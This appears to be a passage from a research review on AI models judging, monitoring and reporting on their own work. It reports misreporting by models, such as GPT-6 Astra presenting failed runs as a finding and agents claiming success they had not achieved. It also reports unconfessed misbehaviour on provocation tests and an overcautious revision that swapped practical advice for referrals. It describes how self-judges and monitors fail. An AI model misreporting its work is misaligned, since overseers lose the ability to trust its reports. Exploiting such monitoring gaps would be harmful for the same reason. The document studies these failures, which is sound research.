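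A simpler method, closer to Constitutional AI, rewarded responses that the model judged good without seeing a rule. It did slightly better than behavior training at making refusals match Gemini's expectations. Writing down a rule first may therefore add little when the aim is to change behavior. A written rule is more clearly useful for helping outsiders know what to expect from the model.

Without safeguards, the model tended to adopt the rule "be safe" for everything, which fits almost any response if the model also decides what "safe" means. A similar problem appeared with Qwen3-8B. It complied with nearly all the training requests, which left almost no refusals for a rule to explain, so a vague rule could score as well as a precise one.

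Pres and colleagues also tested the idea on a task that needs no judge. They trained a model to imitate flips of 100 biased coins and to report each coin's chance of landing heads, then compared its reports with its own flips. On ten coins left out of the consistency training, R², a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model can therefore learn to describe its behavior more accurately without approving its own descriptions. However, the sample is small, and the experiments with written rules used models with only about 8 billion parameters.

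### Checking drafts against principles

Developers can also apply principles while a model is answering, without training it. In *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model drafts a response with the principles in its prompt, then rates the draft from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any rating is too low, the model criticizes the draft and revises it. GPT-4.1 then judges the final responses, counting a score of 1 or 2 as a violation.

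The table shows the percentage of judgments that found a violation, for two sets of principles.

| Model | 12 principles, draft | 12 principles, final | 10 principles, draft | 10 principles, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 7.7 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.3 | 13.3 | 16.9 | 6.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.0 | 2.9 | 13.8 | 7.7 |

The gains are larger than most of those from self-critique without principles, but breaking these principles is often harmless. Bell and colleagues chose unusual principles that developers were unlikely to have trained the models on, such as using gentle humor or referring to US history. In one example, GPT-4.1-mini declined to explain how to harass people online, gave its refusal 1 out of 5 for humor, and added a joke comparing trolls to dinner guests who juggle knives. A missing joke is also easier to notice than a mistake in a proof.

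Bell and colleagues report that the models tended to flag violations in their own drafts where GPT-4.1, the outside judge, would have found none. These false alarms use extra computation and can lead to worse answers. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku judged that its advice on taking lecture notes lacked local resources, it replaced much of the practical detail with suggestions to visit campus offices.

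More revision helped when drafts often broke the principles. On the set of 12 principles, Reflect used five times as many tokens as a simple draft and reduced GPT-4.1-mini's violations to 3.5%. A method that used about 28 times as many tokens as a simple draft reduced them to 1.4%. But on the principles of being helpful, honest and harmless, violations appeared in only 0.27% of the original judgments. Reflect lowered this to 0.20%, while the method that used more tokens raised it to 0.53%. If the test used 500 prompts, these rates amount to about 4, 3 and 8 violations, so the increase is weak evidence of harm.

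### Training a model to revise

In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later trained five models to draft, criticize and revise within a single response. The models first learned the format from examples written mostly by GPT-4.1. Then, during reinforcement learning, a judge compared each revision with its draft, and each draft with the original model's response. The second comparison discourages a model from writing bad drafts to earn a reward for improving them.

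The trained models revised more than 90% of their drafts, while the untrained models revised between 21% and 99% when prompted to check their work. This may not mean that training made the models stricter judges, because two-thirds of the training examples contained a revision and the reward favored successful revisions.

The revisions improved the responses. Claude Opus 4.8 compared responses under principles that the models had not seen in training. It preferred the trained models' responses to those from the original models with the principles in their prompts 82.5% to 94.7% of the time. In a smaller comparison, most human annotators also preferred the trained version of Tulu-3-8B.

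One experiment tested whether a model's own verdicts were good enough for reinforcement learning by using the original Tulu-3-8B as the judge in place of a stronger one. The win rate over the original model was 78.2% after learning from examples alone, 89.2% with Tulu as its own judge and 94.7% with the stronger judge. Tulu's verdicts therefore added useful information, but the stronger judge added more by making fewer mistakes or drawing finer distinctions.

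Bell and colleagues suggest that models are better at evaluating whether a response follows principles than at following them on the first attempt, and their results fit this explanation. They compared the method with Constitutional AI on only one of the five models, Olmo-3-7B. The method did better there too, though the test used new principles and Constitutional AI trains a model on a fixed set.

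### Whether a verdict changes what the model does

A correct verdict helps only if the model acts on it. In *Reflect*, the software forces a revision when a rating is too low. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when nothing forces the model to act on its verdict, in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*. They asked six older models, including GPT-4 Turbo, to translate 94 hateful texts, with or without an instruction to check first whether the text was safe.

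With the check, five of the models produced harmful translations less than 5% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 100% to 27.7%. Each model followed its own verdict in more than 93.5% of cases, refusing texts it labeled harmful and translating texts it labeled safe. So when GPT-3.5 Turbo still translated a hateful text, it had usually judged the text safe.

The models checked a user's text instead of their own answers, so the result doesn't rule out leniency towards their own work. Because all 94 texts were harmful, the experiment also can't show how many harmless texts the check would have blocked.

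The close match may depend on the verdict coming first in the same response, where the model can read it before acting. Llama-3.1-8B instead stated its rules in one conversation and received requests in another, and before training it refused only 36% of the requests its rules implied it would refuse. A developer who wants a model to follow its own judgment should probably ask for it immediately before the action.

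### When a stricter judge helps

Whether a judge should be stricter than the generator depends on what happens to the good responses it rejects. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts break a principle, and revision fixes 80% of the bad drafts it receives. The table compares a strict judge with a lenient one.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts flagged (of 100) | 90 | 30 |
| Good drafts flagged (of 900) | 200 | 10 |
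| Violations left if revision spoils 2% of good drafts | 32 | 76 |
| Violations left if revision spoils 30% of good drafts | 88 | 79 |

More than two-thirds of the strict judge's objections are mistaken, yet it does much better than the lenient judge when revision rarely spoils a good draft. The lenient judge does better once revision spoils more than about 25% of good drafts. If the system refuses to answer instead of revising, the strict judge blocks 200 good responses, which a count of violations would not include.

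Applying a rule more strictly also does harm when the rule is wrong. A judge that applied the CPR rule more consistently, for example, would reject more good advice. A judge can also become less useful as the generator learns to satisfy it. Bell and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini on 1,664 responses revised with the *Reflect* method, and its average score for following the principles when it wasn't shown them rose from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5. But using models trained this way in *Reflect* could produce worse final responses than using an ordinary model.

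The researchers suggest that the trained models had learned to mention principles by name and imitate the form of a good response, so they missed the remaining faults when evaluating their own answers. They also suspect that GPT-4.1 gives higher scores to responses that list the principles, which could have inflated the score of 4.60. To find out how much of such a gain is real, a developer would need people to judge whether the responses actually follow the principles.

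## Models as judges and monitors of their own work in practice

Developers use models to judge models for several everyday purposes, and a bad verdict has different consequences in each. When a model scores a benchmark, the ranking of the competitors is usually what matters. Giving every competitor an extra point leaves the ranking unchanged, and random variation mostly averages out over hundreds of prompts. The ranking changes only if the judge favors a weaker competitor over a stronger one by more than the gap between them.

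When a model reviews an agent's code or actions, each verdict has its own consequences, so errors in different verdicts don't cancel out. Random variation can even help bad work get approved if the agent can resubmit it. For example, a faulty patch with a 20% chance of approval on each attempt has a 67% chance of being approved within five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵).

Developers also ask models to report on their own conduct. A false report can be the most harmful error, because people who read that the work went well may not look any further.

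### Judges and authors from four model families

Benchmark organizers can stop a model from scoring its own answers but still let it score those of other models in its family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in *Who Judges Matters*. They collected answers to 194 prompts from four open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. They then used a judge from each family, none of which evaluated its own answers. Each judge compared every pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts.

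The table shows the average share of comparisons that each family won, with ties counting as half. The differences come from unrounded figures.

| Author family | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 |

Every family did better with its own judge than with other judges, by 6.7 percentage points on average. Comparing how one judge treats its own family with how it treats the others is a more obvious calculation, but it mixes quality with favoritism. It makes Qwen look heavily biased, at 0.160, and Yi look neutral, at −0.004, when the judges generally rated Qwen's answers highest and Yi's lowest.

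To separate the two, Awuni and colleagues write the support that judge j gives to author family c as

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc,

where b_c is the general quality of the family's answers and γ_jc is any extra support from that judge. The four values of b add up to zero, so the other three families average −b/3 when one family has quality b. The same holds for γ. Comparing authors under one judge therefore gives (4/3)(b + γ), while comparing judges on one author gives (4/3)γ, which leaves quality out. Quality had added 0.084 to Qwen's score and taken 0.080 from Yi's.

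People also labeled 400 of the pairs. Accounting for their preferences did not shrink the effect, but this is a weak check. The two people whose labels the researchers used agreed on only 266 pairs. The judges matched them on 57.1% of those pairs, while always giving the most common label would have matched them on 42.1%. All the models date from 2024, and the study included no closed models or tasks with checkable answers.

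The result fits the idea that judges favor familiar text. On average, judges gave each token a probability of about 0.50 when a model from the same family had written the answer and 0.25 otherwise. Including this difference in the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the favoritism, because models from the same family may also share standards for a good answer.

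The order of the answers was a bigger problem than model family. Swapping the answers reversed 55.4% of the verdicts. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability p, independently each time, two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which can't exceed one half, so random variation alone can't explain the reversals. Gemma's rate of 78.8% would be expected from a judge that picks the first answer 88% of the time, regardless of content.

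Awuni and colleagues counted a pair as a tie if the verdict reversed when the answers switched order. This cancels the effect of order but also hides any family preference in those pairs, so their estimate of 6.7 points may be too low. Among pairs with stable verdicts, the preference was 21.1 points, but those pairs are a selected group in which some judges appear much more often than others.

They also report that 18.5% of outcomes changed, relative to a balanced panel, when one judge shared a model family with a competitor. Family bias can't account for all of this. Many comparisons were close, so just removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes.

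### A bias that leaves the ranking unchanged

In *CSWBench*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write Chinese stories that switch into English where it suits the characters and the scene. Two of the twelve, GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also judged the stories. The researchers hid who had written each story and averaged the two judges' scores, which were out of 20.

Three people rated 180 of the short stories and 144 of the long ones. The researchers measured each judge's generosity by subtracting the average human score for a story from the judge's score. On the short stories, the GPT judge was 0.45 points more generous to its own work than to work from other families, and 0.52 points more generous to work from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. It therefore favoured its model family rather than itself in particular. The DeepSeek judge did not clearly favour its own work.

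The researchers then dropped the GPT judge's scores for all GPT models, leaving only the DeepSeek judge's. The ranking of the twelve models stayed the same for both short and long stories.

A judge's bias may leave a ranking unchanged for several reasons. Averaging two judges' scores halves the effect of either one's bias, so a bias of 0.5 adds only 0.25 to the final score. If the bias raises the scores of three related models equally, their order relative to each other stays the same. The other models may also be too far behind for the bias to matter. On the long stories, the lowest-scoring GPT model led the best model from another family by 0.386 points, so a bias of 0.25 could not have reversed their order.

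The scores for short stories were closer. GPT-5.6-Terra scored 15.410 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in fourth place, scored 15.302. Subtracting 0.25 from each GPT model's score would put DeepSeek-V4-Flash about level with GPT-5.5 at the top. The order stayed the same in the researchers' check only because the DeepSeek judge also gave the GPT models high scores.

Given the published averages, the DeepSeek judge alone must have scored all three GPT models above 15.302 for the order to hold. The GPT judge's average can then exceed the DeepSeek judge's by at most 0.47 points for GPT-5.5, 0.40 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 0.22 for GPT-5.6-Terra. Across all the short stories that people rated, the GPT judge scored about 0.47 points higher than the DeepSeek judge. Measured against the DeepSeek judge, the GPT judge's scores were apparently no more lenient for GPT models than for others.

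This comparison is rough because it combines a sample of 180 stories with averages over 4,884, but both judges may favor the GPT models' writing more than the human raters did. If so, Awuni and colleagues' method of comparing judges on the same author would find little family bias, and dropping one judge would not reveal the shared preference. The unchanged ranking shows that the two judges agree, but not that people would rank the models the same way.

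The human ratings were not enough to determine whether the GPT judge favored its own long stories. The estimated difference between its own stories and all others was 0.10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.37 to 1.48.

A judge's preferences can also enter outside scoring. GPT-5.6-Sol helped write the prompts and marked which English passages counted as switches. In a smaller test, Jiang and colleagues had a Qwen model mark the passages instead, and scores on the long stories differed by an average of 0.745 points. This was more than the family effect, though the rankings stayed similar.

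Awuni and colleagues compared their 6.7-point effect with the gaps between neighboring models in the top ten on AlpacaEval 2.0, which ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers. The effect was larger than eight of the nine gaps, and the median gap was 1.09 points. The two measures are different, so this indicates only that a bias of that size could matter.

### Reviewing finished work

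A reviewer has to apply a fixed standard, so favoritism can do harm even if it affects every model equally. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes to a program and 50 are faulty. A reviewer that catches 80% of the faults lets 10 through. If leniency towards its own work lowers that rate to 60%, as could happen in the follow-up format that Khullar and colleagues tested, it lets 20 through, and a log of its approvals would look almost the same.

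Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, compares models with its employees on real work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, scored against the criteria an employee's work would have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would still have rejected or revised that work if an employee had submitted it.

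*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including two newer ones, and none met the employee standard. A model that misses the standard might still prefer its own output to better human work. That preference would be a mistake in judgment as well as a difference of opinion, because people set the standard.

A model could make such a mistake without favoring its own work. In the earlier test, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but crammed too much information into a graph, while a human designer made a clean, simple one. A model that thinks fuller graphs are better would make the cluttered version and then choose it, whoever had made it. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by testing whether the model also prefers another model's cluttered graph to the designer's. Roytburg and colleagues used the same logic in their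 control for evaluator uncertainty.

For a developer, the problem would be much the same under either explanation. An agent that rates its own draft above something better may stop improving it, and showing it a good human example may not help.

A reviewer can also share a fault with the model it reviews. MINT's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues with "activation oracles", models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers made one version of the open model OLMo-2 fixated on Italian food and another on military submarines, then trained an oracle from each. Each oracle detected the other model's fixation but tended to miss its own, and a test with 20 models with secret words showed the same pattern.

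The researchers planted these faults, which were narrow, and an oracle reads activations instead of finished work. Still, the experiment varies whether the checker started from a model with the same fault, which is what matters here. The oracles could detect fixations in general, so a lack of skill can't explain what they missed.

### Reports on a model's own conduct

A model's account of its work can mislead even when nothing suggests that the model meant to deceive. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. According to Hong and colleagues, it then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

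In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gains.

*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to train a model to report more honestly on its own answers. After GPT-5 Thinking answers, it is asked for a "confession", in which it lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, says whether it followed each one, and mentions anything it was unsure about. A judge model scores the confession only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated loses no reward by admitting it.

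The method depends on honesty being the easiest way to earn the confession reward. This is plausible when the evidence is in the conversation, because describing what happened takes less work than inventing a consistent cover story. It is less certain when the judge model can't tell what happened, since a convincing denial could score as highly as the truth.

OpenAI reports that, averaged over tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of all responses. If it misbehaved in 20% of responses, for example, it would have left 22% of its misbehavior unreported (4.4 / 20). Training made confessions only modestly more honest, because the untrained model already admitted a good deal when asked.

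Most missed cases seem to occur because the model doesn't realize it has done something wrong. Separate rewards can't fix that, because a model can only confess to what it recognizes. If GPT-6 Astra mistook its failed runs for a discovery, an honest confession would have repeated the error. Models also sometimes confess to things they did not do, often because the instructions were unclear. Since a confession comes after the answer, it can alert someone to a harmful action but can't prevent it.

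### How the practical measures compare

The easiest measure is to move the work into a fresh context before the model judges it. For code review, this measure has the most direct evidence, from tests by Khullar and colleagues. A fresh context can't change preferences the model has in every conversation, and there is only weak evidence that it helps a model find more planted errors.

Hiding who wrote a text removes the effect of authorship labels, which Chae and colleagues found could raise or lower a score by a few tenths of a point. This is worth doing because it takes almost no effort, but a judge can still respond to the text itself. Jiang and colleagues hid the authors' names throughout, and the GPT judge still scored GPT stories more generously than people did.

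Choosing a judge from another family should remove most of the advantage that Awuni and colleagues measured and some inherited blind spots. However, the new judge has its own preferences. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that judges with different trained characters gave different scores to identical stories, but favored their own family only slightly. The new judge also has to be good enough, since a weaker judge from another family slightly lowered accuracy in Jain's test.

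A mixed panel dilutes each judge's bias but doesn't remove it. If each of the four families in Awuni and colleagues' study had one judge on a panel, each family would get a quarter of its own advantage. Gemma would get 2.1 points and Llama 0.9, so Gemma would unfairly gain about 1.3 points on Llama. Without the Llama judge, that gain would be 2.8 points. A new company's model would face a similar disadvantage if the panel had no judge from its family. A panel also can't correct a preference that all its judges share.

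Of these measures, only comparing verdicts with human labels or tests shows whether the others have worked. Software tests are best where they exist, because they don't depend on anyone's taste, but they miss faults that nobody wrote a test for. Human labels cover more but are much more expensive. Jiang and colleagues estimated the GPT judge's favoritism towards its own work to within about 0.25 points with 180 short stories, but only to within about 1.4 points with 144 long ones. Since the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, matching the short-story precision would take ratings of about 33 times as many long stories, nearly all of the 4,800 in the benchmark.
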